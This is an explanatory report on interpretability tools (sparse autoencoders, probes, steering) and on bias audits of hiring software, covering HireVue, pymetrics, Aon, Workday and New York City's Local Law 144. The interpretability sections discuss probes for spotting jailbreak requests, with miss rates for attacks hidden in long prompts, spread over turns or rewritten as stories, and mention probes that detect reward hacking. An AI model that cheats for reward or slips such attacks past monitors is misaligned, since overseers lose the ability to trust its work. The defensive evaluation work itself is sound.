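Methods that were good at detection were not necessarily good at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, and choosing SAE features that were better for detection did not improve steering. A vendor that shows its tool can recognise a behaviour still has to show that the tool can change that behaviour.

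Jørgensen and Hansen give the strongest reply on steering. They labelled SAE features using tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the features that best matched a tag. With tags from several of the sites, steering did about as well as the light retraining in AxBench, but still worse than a plain-language instruction. This shows that AxBench understated what SAEs can do when the labels are good. However, Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had already found a good feature, whereas a customer starts with a problem that may have no matching feature. They also call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it "less useful in production".

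### Whether SAEs improve probes

If SAE features matched a model's own concepts, a probe built on a few relevant features should be less likely to learn spurious patterns in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. It considered a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard methods does best on a validation set, then added SAE probes to the options.

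With plenty of data, the practitioner picked the SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve average performance when data were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, they also did worse on average than an ordinary probe when some training labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

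Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on requests from other sources, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

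Google DeepMind had trained and released these SAEs, so its researchers had reason to want a better result. In response, they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this was an unfair test. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a harmful request may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Marks thinks a fairer test is whether people can use their understanding of features to fix a model. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues removed gender-related features from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, without using data labelled by gender. That is close to what a buyer of bias mitigation wants, but Marks concedes that deleting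 gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

Marks also argues that a linear probe used only to raise alarms should not count as interpretability, because nobody learns anything about how the model works from it. Such a probe may be a good alarm, but a vendor should not describe it as an explanation of the model.

### What a readable label leaves out

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" that recognised English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" but was excellent at recognising places in Italy.

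Mistakes like the one about living rooms are easy to make because labelling starts from passages on which a feature is active. Those passages can show that the label fits what the feature picks up, but not what the feature misses.

Suppose Tamarind, the invented résumé screener, runs on a language model, and its vendor finds a feature labelled "penalises parental leave". The vendor sells a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active. An employer checks 10,000 assessments by removing any parental leave from each résumé and seeing whether the score rises.

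| | Tamarind penalised leave | Tamarind did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 10 |
| No alarm | 110 | 9,790 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Recall is the share of real cases that set off an alarm, here 90 of 200, or 45 percent. Perhaps the feature responds to "maternity leave" but not to "took a year out after my son was born".

An employer that reviewed only the alarms would find nine out of ten correct and would probably conclude that the label was accurate, without learning that the monitor had missed more than half the cases. If it also checked 100 randomly chosen assessments without alarms, it would still have about a one in three chance of finding no missed cases. If it checked 1,000, it would typically find about 11, which would put recall somewhere between 32 and 62 percent.

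This monitor might still be worth buying, since it finds 90 applicants whom Tamarind treated badly. But when it doesn't flag an applicant, that is only weak evidence that Tamarind treated them fairly.

In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* announced probes that detect reward hacking, in which an AI system cheats to earn a good score instead of doing its task. Its full title includes the claim "we can catch them at scale". Scale refers to how much activity the probes can check, and a buyer would also want to know what share of the cheating they miss.

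### Probes at work in Gemini

The best evidence for probes comes from Google DeepMind, which uses them itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini, Google's language model.

The chosen probe had a weighted error rate of 2.6 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model doing the same job, and it cost over 10,000 times less to run. For a company that handles millions of requests a day, that saving is well worth the higher error rate. Sending the 8 percent of requests that were hardest for the probe to a language model appeared to reduce errors further, although the margins of error were wide.

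Kramár and colleagues also published the failures. The table shows the share of attacks that each method missed.

| Type of attack | Plain linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in a very long prompt | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Spread over several turns of conversation | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Using known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Rewritten by an AI as part of a story | 48% | 42% | 21% |

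The plain probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its scores over all the tokens. If a short attack sits among 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average barely changes. The chosen probe does a more elaborate calculation on each token, then scores ten tokens at a time and outputs the highest score.

A linear probe had scored 0.999 in the earlier study at the same company, which used different attacks and shorter prompts. As with Workado's detector, a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the test inputs. A buyer should ask for results on prompts as long and deceptive as those its own system will face.

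### Discoveries and debugging

SAEs look more useful for discovery. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They fixed the data before training their probes, which may partly explain the linear probe's excellent result. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct, but later found that an ordinary probe could identify them too.

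Goodfire also says it found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying the internals of a model trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical marks on DNA. It found features in Evo 2, a model of genomes, that correspond to known biological structures, and published that work in *Nature*.

Low recall matters much less for this kind of work. A biomarker that holds up in new patients is valuable even if the tool missed ten others, and doctors can test it without trusting any label. But an employer that wants assurance about Tamarind needs to know what the tool missed.

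None of the comparisons above tested Silico, so they do not show that it fails. They are also a poor guide to where Goodfire is heading. The company retired its SAE demonstration and programming interface in February 2026, according to AI Engineer, though Silico still includes SAEs. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers can mostly study a model's own neurons directly, without an SAE, but calls this a working hypothesis. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence that neurons are "concisely describable" and that their behaviour is predictable.

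If that research holds up, it could give Silico better labels than the ones that did badly in AxBench. A customer would still need to know how many faults the product misses. The customer could test this by planting 50 known faults in a test copy of a model, without telling Goodfire, and counting how many Silico finds.

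## Fairness claims by HireVue, pymetrics and Aon

In 2020, before any law required it, two American vendors of hiring tests paid outsiders to check whether their products were fair. HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, hired a consultancy, and pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games, hired computer scientists at Northeastern University. Both vendors passed, but their auditors checked very different things.

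### HireVue's audit

HireVue's auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her book criticising the use of algorithms, *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's ready-made tests for early-career candidates. Candidates answered interview questions on camera and played games, and software scored them on eight qualities, including adaptability. In the case ORCAA studied, the employer interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

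ORCAA left out HireVue's custom tests, which predict outcomes that the customer chooses, such as sales. It also warned that the case it had studied was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

The audit consisted mostly of conversations. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the tests could fail, and worked out remedies with the company. ORCAA also read HireVue's documents about bias testing, but its report contains no analysis of code or training data, as VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* points out. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said the company had not limited ORCAA's access, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

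Conversations can reveal problems that selection rates don't show. HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. ORCAA's audit prompted HireVue to check who these candidates were. HireVue found differences between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". It then let the algorithm score short answers too, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. ORCAA gives no figures comparing the algorithm's scores with a person's, so it is unclear whether the change helped the candidates.

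ORCAA's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also concluded that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained reviewers or standard psychometric tests would have given. But if reviewers mark candidates down for an accent, software that imitates them will probably do the same. HireVue had not yet finished its study of accents.

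In its announcement, HireVue (2021) quoted the auditor, ORCAA, as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised". ORCAA had written "The assessments", in a report about the ready-made tests, so the bracketed word made the finding seem to cover everything HireVue sold. HireVue disclosed in the next sentence that ORCAA had audited one early-career assessment, but called this "a representative use case", which is close to the opposite of what ORCAA had written.

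Few readers would have noticed, because HireVue made people accept a legal agreement before reading the report. Engler (2021) wrote in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* that he would have quoted the relevant passages but had been forced to agree not to share the document. Anyone who accepted the agreement could check HireVue's summary but could not easily show others a mistake in it.

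Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, also objected that ORCAA had not examined the most criticized tests, including those that used facial analysis. HireVue had removed facial analysis from new tests but was phasing it out of older ones only as they came up for annual review. Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue was turning a thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral".

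HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied to VentureBeat that the company had mischaracterised the audit. Zuloaga said that ORCAA had asked to study a single use case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates took. But Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. ORCAA's report records only that the firm encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case, which doesn't settle the disagreement.

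O'Neil said she could not comment. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, suggested that complaints about how HireVue released the results reflected a lack of legal standards for audits. This is partly right, since no rule specified what an audit had to cover, but HireVue could have repeated its auditor's warning without being required to.

### pymetrics' audit

pymetrics built a separate model for each job. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's strong performers played the games, and the model learned how their play differed from that of other people in pymetrics' database. Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a test group of past players, usually more than 10,000, whose sex and race it knew. It kept only models whose impact ratios were at least 0.8.

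Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the audit, which Northeastern carried out in the summer of 2020. The auditors and pymetrics agreed on five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups?
- Did the models use sex or race as inputs?
- Could an employer get a biased model past the tests by supplying distorted data?
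- Could pymetrics' own staff release an unfair model, by accident or on purpose?
- Did the way pymetrics prepared its data make the tests misleading?

The auditors had far more access than ORCAA had used. They read the source code and the records of seven completed projects, five of which pymetrics had picked at random. They also received the full data for one project, and they watched a pymetrics employee build and release a model to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use.

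pymetrics agreed to pay $104,465 in three instalments, according to the contract, which Northeastern University signed and later published. The money went to the university as a grant, and Wilson and colleagues report that all of it arrived before they delivered their findings. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run. The university had the final say over the report, although pymetrics could read any publication 30 days in advance and start fixing faults. These are good safeguards. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, but the auditors wrote a separate final report without them.

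pymetrics passed on all five questions. The code applied the rule correctly, and the models did not use sex or race. The auditors fed the system distorted data and could not get a biased model through unflagged. They did find that nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the bias test and uploading a model anyway. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable. They also found that some groups had more missing data than others, but this made little difference to the bias tests.

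The researchers had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to examine combinations of sex and race, such as Black women. They did not check the yearly tests that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, because as computer scientists they did not feel qualified to judge that.

Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, which offers a course in AI auditing. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), he dismissed reports like those for HireVue and pymetrics as "a consulting gig". That is too harsh on the Northeastern team, which tried to break the system and published its terms. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, also by Engler, is more persuasive. It says the pymetrics audit went much deeper than HireVue's, and suggests that, under clear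 standards, HireVue's might count only as a case study or review.

### How a poor test can pass the four-fifths rule

Given enough applicants, a lottery would almost always pass the four-fifths rule because it selects every group at about the same rate, but the employer would learn nothing from it about who can do the job. pymetrics searched for models that met the rule, so the fact that its models met it showed that the search had worked, not that the games measured anything useful.

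A test can have a perfect impact ratio and still treat one group much worse. For example, it could select men and women at the same rate but predict job performance well for men and no better than chance for women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Could do the job well | 500 | 500 |
| Passed the test | 500 | 500 |
| Passed and could do the job well | 400 | 250 |

The impact ratio is 1.0, yet a capable man has an 80 percent chance of passing and a capable woman only 50 percent. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss this difference. Detecting it would require data on how people performed at work, ideally including some who had failed the test.

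The law gives vendors little reason to show that their tests predict job performance. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule require that evidence only if a test has an adverse impact, so a vendor that keeps its ratios above 0.8 can often avoid providing it.

pymetrics did require its models to meet a minimum standard of prediction, but this concerned how well they recognised people who resembled the employer's current strong performers. It also showed the auditors a confidential presentation on whether the games worked, and Wilson and colleagues urged it to publish the results.

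Frida Polli, who co-founded pymetrics and was its chief executive at the time, told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices fail it. This is a reasonable defence of using the rule, since a biased interviewer is a poor alternative, though a lottery would also do better than that interviewer on this measure.

### pymetrics' results with real applicants

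*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later examined how pymetrics' models treated real applicants, using about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. pymetrics deserves credit for supplying the data voluntarily, with no power to veto the findings.

Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers analyzed each job separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in about 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6 percent). Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

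Pooling can hide a problem like this. Here is an invented example with two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 102 of 200 | 0.85 |

The vendor can truthfully report an overall ratio of 0.85, but this does not help the Black applicants for Job A. An employer that hires only for Job A would also learn little from it.

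These results do not show that the Northeastern auditors made a mistake. They had checked models before release, on a test group that pymetrics had assembled, and had warned that this group might not resemble actual applicants. But the final report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, was less careful in its summary, which confirmed that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". A buyer could easily take this as a statement about real applicants.

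Most applicants in the 2026 study did not report their race, and those who did may differ from the rest. Bommasani and colleagues required each gap to be statistically significant and corrected for the number of positions they tested, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the cases. However, adverse impact does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a test that is related to the job, and the researchers did not examine whether these tests were job-related.

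Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). According to the article's headline, bias affected over 25 percent of Black applicants, but that figure refers to applications. A higher share of applicants, 30.7 percent, applied to at least one affected position.

### Aon and "no possibility of bias"

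Aon, a large consulting firm, says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the FTC to investigate how the firm marketed them. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) quotes web pages that called Aon's tests "bias-free" and promised "no adverse impact". A guide for candidates said there was "no possibility of bias" because online tests need no supervisors. This is a bad argument, because the questions can still put some people at a disadvantage even when there is no supervisor to be prejudiced.

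The disability allegations concern ADEPT-15, a personality test, and vidAssess-AI, a video interview tool built on it. The ACLU argues that ADEPT-15 measures traits closely tied to autism, depression and anxiety, and that most jobs probably do not require those traits. For example, a test that gives higher scores to people who enjoy the company of strangers might screen out an excellent autistic bookkeeper.

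Aon described a case study in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. This evidence is relevant but has the same weakness as pymetrics' pooled figures. If wheelchair users do well and autistic candidates do badly, their combined pass rate can still be similar to that of other candidates. Many candidates also keep their disabilities private. And the Americans with Disabilities Act protects individuals whom a test screens out because of a disability, even if average pass rates are similar.

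In a study of gridChallenge, a game-like test of cognitive ability, Aon itself reported that non-white test takers scored lower on average than white ones, with the largest gap for Black test takers, according to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024).

The impact ratio depends on the pass mark as well as the gap in average scores, so a gap alone does not establish adverse impact. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. If 90 percent of the higher-scoring group pass, about 78 percent of the other group do, and the ratio is 0.87. If the pass mark is raised so that only 50 percent of the higher-scoring group pass, the other group's pass rate drops to about 31 percent and the ratio to 0.62. An employer that sets its own pass mark could get either result from the same test, so a vendor can't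 promise "no adverse impact" for such a test unless it also controls how customers use it.

The ACLU had also filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission against Aon and an employer, on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant who had taken two of the tests. Both matters were still pending in mid-2024, according to *AI hiring tools under attack*, an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. The ACLU's allegations were therefore untested at that point, and the FTC has no duty to act on a complaint from an advocacy group.

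### Mobley v. Workday and vendors' liability

American discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers. An employer that uses a discriminatory test can be liable even if the vendor promised the test was fair. It is less clear whether a rejected applicant can also sue the vendor.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

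Federal law defines an employer to include the employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if Mobley's allegations were true. He alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the job of deciding which applicants to reject and which to consider further, which they traditionally did themselves. Lin distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants but which takes no part in the decision. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

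In May 2025 Lin let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, in a preliminary ruling that she could revisit. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Lin did not decide whether the software discriminates or whether Workday had acted as an agent.

The agent theory makes sense for tools like these. The positions in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to look closely at people the model had not recommended. The vendor is also the only party that can see some of the harm, because each employer sees only its own rejections. Among people who applied to ten positions that pymetrics screened, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 percent were recommended for none of them, more than chance would predict.

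Under the theory, plaintiffs could also cite vendors' marketing against them. Aon advertised that one customer had used its assessment to screen out 62 percent of applicants. A vendor that advertises such results will find it hard to argue in court that it merely supplied software.

Fisher Phillips' *AI screening systems face fresh scrutiny* advises employers to ensure that outside vendors commit explicitly to being bias-free. Such a clause might help an employer recover its losses after a lawsuit, but no test can support that promise. An employer would do better to require impact ratios for each job, calculated from its own applicants, along with evidence that the vendor's test predicts performance in that job.

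## New York City's bias-audit law

HireVue and pymetrics agreed with their auditors on what the audits would cover, and no law required them to publish anything. New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, which its council passed in November 2021. The law bars employers from using certain hiring software in the city unless an independent auditor has compared its results by sex and race within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023.

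### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) includes the law, the department's rules and its official guidance. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic group, so a full audit contains 23 impact ratios. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many members of each group scored above the median of all applicants, as Gem did. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

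These requirements go further than the pymetrics audit, which did not examine combinations of sex and race. But they do not cover disability, age or pregnancy.

The auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The vendor may still commission the audit. The department does not approve auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

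The employer must post the audit results in the jobs section of its website, including the number of applicants in each group and the source of the data. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use such a tool, and which characteristics the tool assesses, at least ten business days in advance. A general notice in the jobs section is enough.

The notice must explain how to request another selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this as a right to "opt out". Under the rules, employers do not have to provide an alternative, so they can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an accommodation.

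The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool daily for a year could owe as much as $546,500. If a light audit costs $5,000, as in the earlier Tamarind example, even a 1 percent chance of paying the full penalty would make the audit worth buying. The law could therefore work with modest enforcement, as long as employers believe there is some.

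### No pass mark

An employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 even if its audit shows large disparities. The department's guidance states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Its rules include an invented example of an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 75 percent of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25 percent of Asian women do, an impact ratio of 0.33. The law would let the employer publish that ratio and keep using the tool.

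Federal, state and city bans on discrimination still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A buyer can't learn Tamarind's impact ratios from the claim that it "complies with Local Law 144".

There are good reasons not to set a pass mark. In another of the department's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A pass mark of 0.8 would have made the tool's legality depend on that one applicant. It would also have encouraged vendors to search for models that meet it, as pymetrics did.

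### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it produces an output such as a score, ranking or recommendation and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a use meets this test only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

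Suppose an employer averages Tamarind's score and a recruiter's rating with equal weight. The employer needs no audit because the score does not outweigh the rating, even though a low score can easily lead to rejection. If the employer raised the score's weight to 51 percent, it would need an audit.

Suppose Tamarind ranks 2,000 applicants and the recruiter carefully reads the top 100 résumés. The ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 1,900, though the employer may say that a person makes the decision and considers many factors. Under the department's guidance, the law covers screening at any point in the hiring process, so the better reading is that this employer needs an audit. But the employer decides for itself whether it needs one, and does not have to explain that decision to anyone in advance.

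It is hard to find out how many employers comply with the law. Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched employers' websites systematically for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). An employer with no audit on its website might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

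Gerchick and colleagues also summarise a separate study in which Groves and colleagues analysed the public comments on the city's draft rules and concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool. The department said its change to the definition ensured "greater focus".

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The gap is weak evidence of how many companies break the law, because such software may only store applications, and some of the companies may have had no relevant jobs in New York.

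### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. Two of the six researchers worked at the ACLU, which has campaigned on hiring software and filed the complaint against Aon. The team published its data and code, so others can check the results.

The researchers found 44 reports from 31 organisations. A report can cover several tools or jobs, and they counted each combination as a separate audit, for a total of 116. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public register. Some companies had also overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

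| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Used data from real applicants | 75% of reports |
| Used test data | 16% of reports |
| Did not make the type of data clear | 9% of reports |
| Had at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| Had at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Lacked the sex or race of some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Did not say when the employer first used the tool | 86% of audits |
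| Did not name the job | 62% of audits |

The 53 percent figure sounds worse than it is because a full audit includes 23 ratios, any of which could be low. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. If the other 4 percent were spread randomly across full audits, about 60 percent of those audits would contain at least one low ratio. The 53 percent and 96 percent figures are therefore compatible, and some of the low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups.

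When Gerchick and colleagues treated each breakdown in an audit as a separate set of results, 23 percent of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. In 41 percent of those sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

These figures cover only the employers that published audits, which may not be typical. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has an incentive to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

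The law compares each group's rate with that of the group with the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1. Most of the audits that reported ratios above 1 came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. Before comparing two employers' ratios, readers therefore need to check that the auditors calculated them in the same way.

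### Random scores and pooled data

The law permits test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department has never defined that phrase or set standards for the test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. When scores are random, about half of any large group will score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

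The department forbids employers from guessing applicants' sex or race or using software to infer them. It is unclear how this rule fits with BABL AI's audit of HackerRank's plagiarism detector, which relied on inferred labels. The ban may apply only to records of real applicants.

Audits that use real data have another problem, because the rules let auditors pool records from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own records or has never used the tool before. The employers in the pool do not have to be hiring for similar jobs. The pymetrics data showed that a good overall ratio can hide a bad one for a particular job, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it.

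They also found identical results, which they call "silent duplicates", in audits posted by different employers. Audits of HireVue tools on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. DCI conducted every audit in which the researchers found duplicates, and all but one described HireVue tools. The researchers could not identify the cause in every case. Pooling data across employers is a plausible and legal explanation, but a candidate who finds an audit on Pfizer's website will naturally assume it describes how the tool treats Pfizer applicants.

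Yearly audits did not always produce new information either. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, which would end the duty to audit them. But several of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants decline to state their sex or race, and the audits leave them out of the calculations. In several audits, the people left out far outnumbered those included.

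Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected a, and another x applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie in the range

a / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

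In a larger audit of Tamarind, for example, the tool might select 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the reported impact ratio is 0.8. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 80 / 300, or 0.27, if the tool selected none of them, to 180 / 300, or 0.6, if it selected all of them. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

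When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70 percent of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They present these limits as a demonstration and acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They therefore also tried assuming that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, and the share with a lower limit below 0.8 fell to 28 percent. Under this assumption, 50 of the 100 unknown applicants in the Tamarind example would be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.64 and 1.04 if the men's rate stayed at 0.5.

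Neither percentage estimates how many tools fall below 0.8, since a tool is very unlikely to have rejected every unknown member of a group. But much smaller differences can matter near the threshold. If Tamarind selected 15 of the 50 unknown women and 25 of the 50 unknown men, the true impact ratio would be 0.76, but Tamarind's vendor could still report 0.8.

The problem is most serious for small groups. Native American and Pacific Islander applicants were often so few that even a little missing data meant their ratios could have been almost anything.

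Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how often the tool selected people of unknown sex or race. Employers already have this information. The selection rate would not reveal who those people were, but if the tool selected 50 percent of applicants whose sex and race were known and 10 percent of the others, readers would have good reason to distrust ratios based only on the first group.

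### How vendors and auditors described the results

The law does not require companies to prove that their hiring software is unbiased, although one news headline from when it took effect said they would have to prove it "isn't sexist or racist". Some vendors and auditors described their audits as though they had provided such proof.

Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit apparently did not report the number of applicants in each group or whether any had been left out. The law requires calculations only for sex and race, so no audit under it could have supported a claim about "any biases".

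Warden AI's dashboard for Beamery, another vendor of hiring software, marked results green, yellow or red, and every result was green. The audit relied entirely on test data. Test data can be useful, as with Warden's matched profiles for Whippy, but the colour does not show which kind of test the tool passed.

BABL AI's audits of an Eightfold tool gave verdicts of "passed", even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published BABL AI audit with a verdict of "failed", so readers can't learn much from a pass. This doesn't show that the firm passes everyone, since a vendor that fails can fix its tool and commission another audit before publishing anything. BABL AI tends to be more candid in its reports about their limits than a one-word verdict suggests, as it was in the Gem audit.

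Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law is so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick favourable data and still comply. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also report critical problems with the law's data requirements, its choice of metrics and the groups it covers. They work for Eticas, which built software for these audits, so they had a commercial reason to criticise the law less.

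### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

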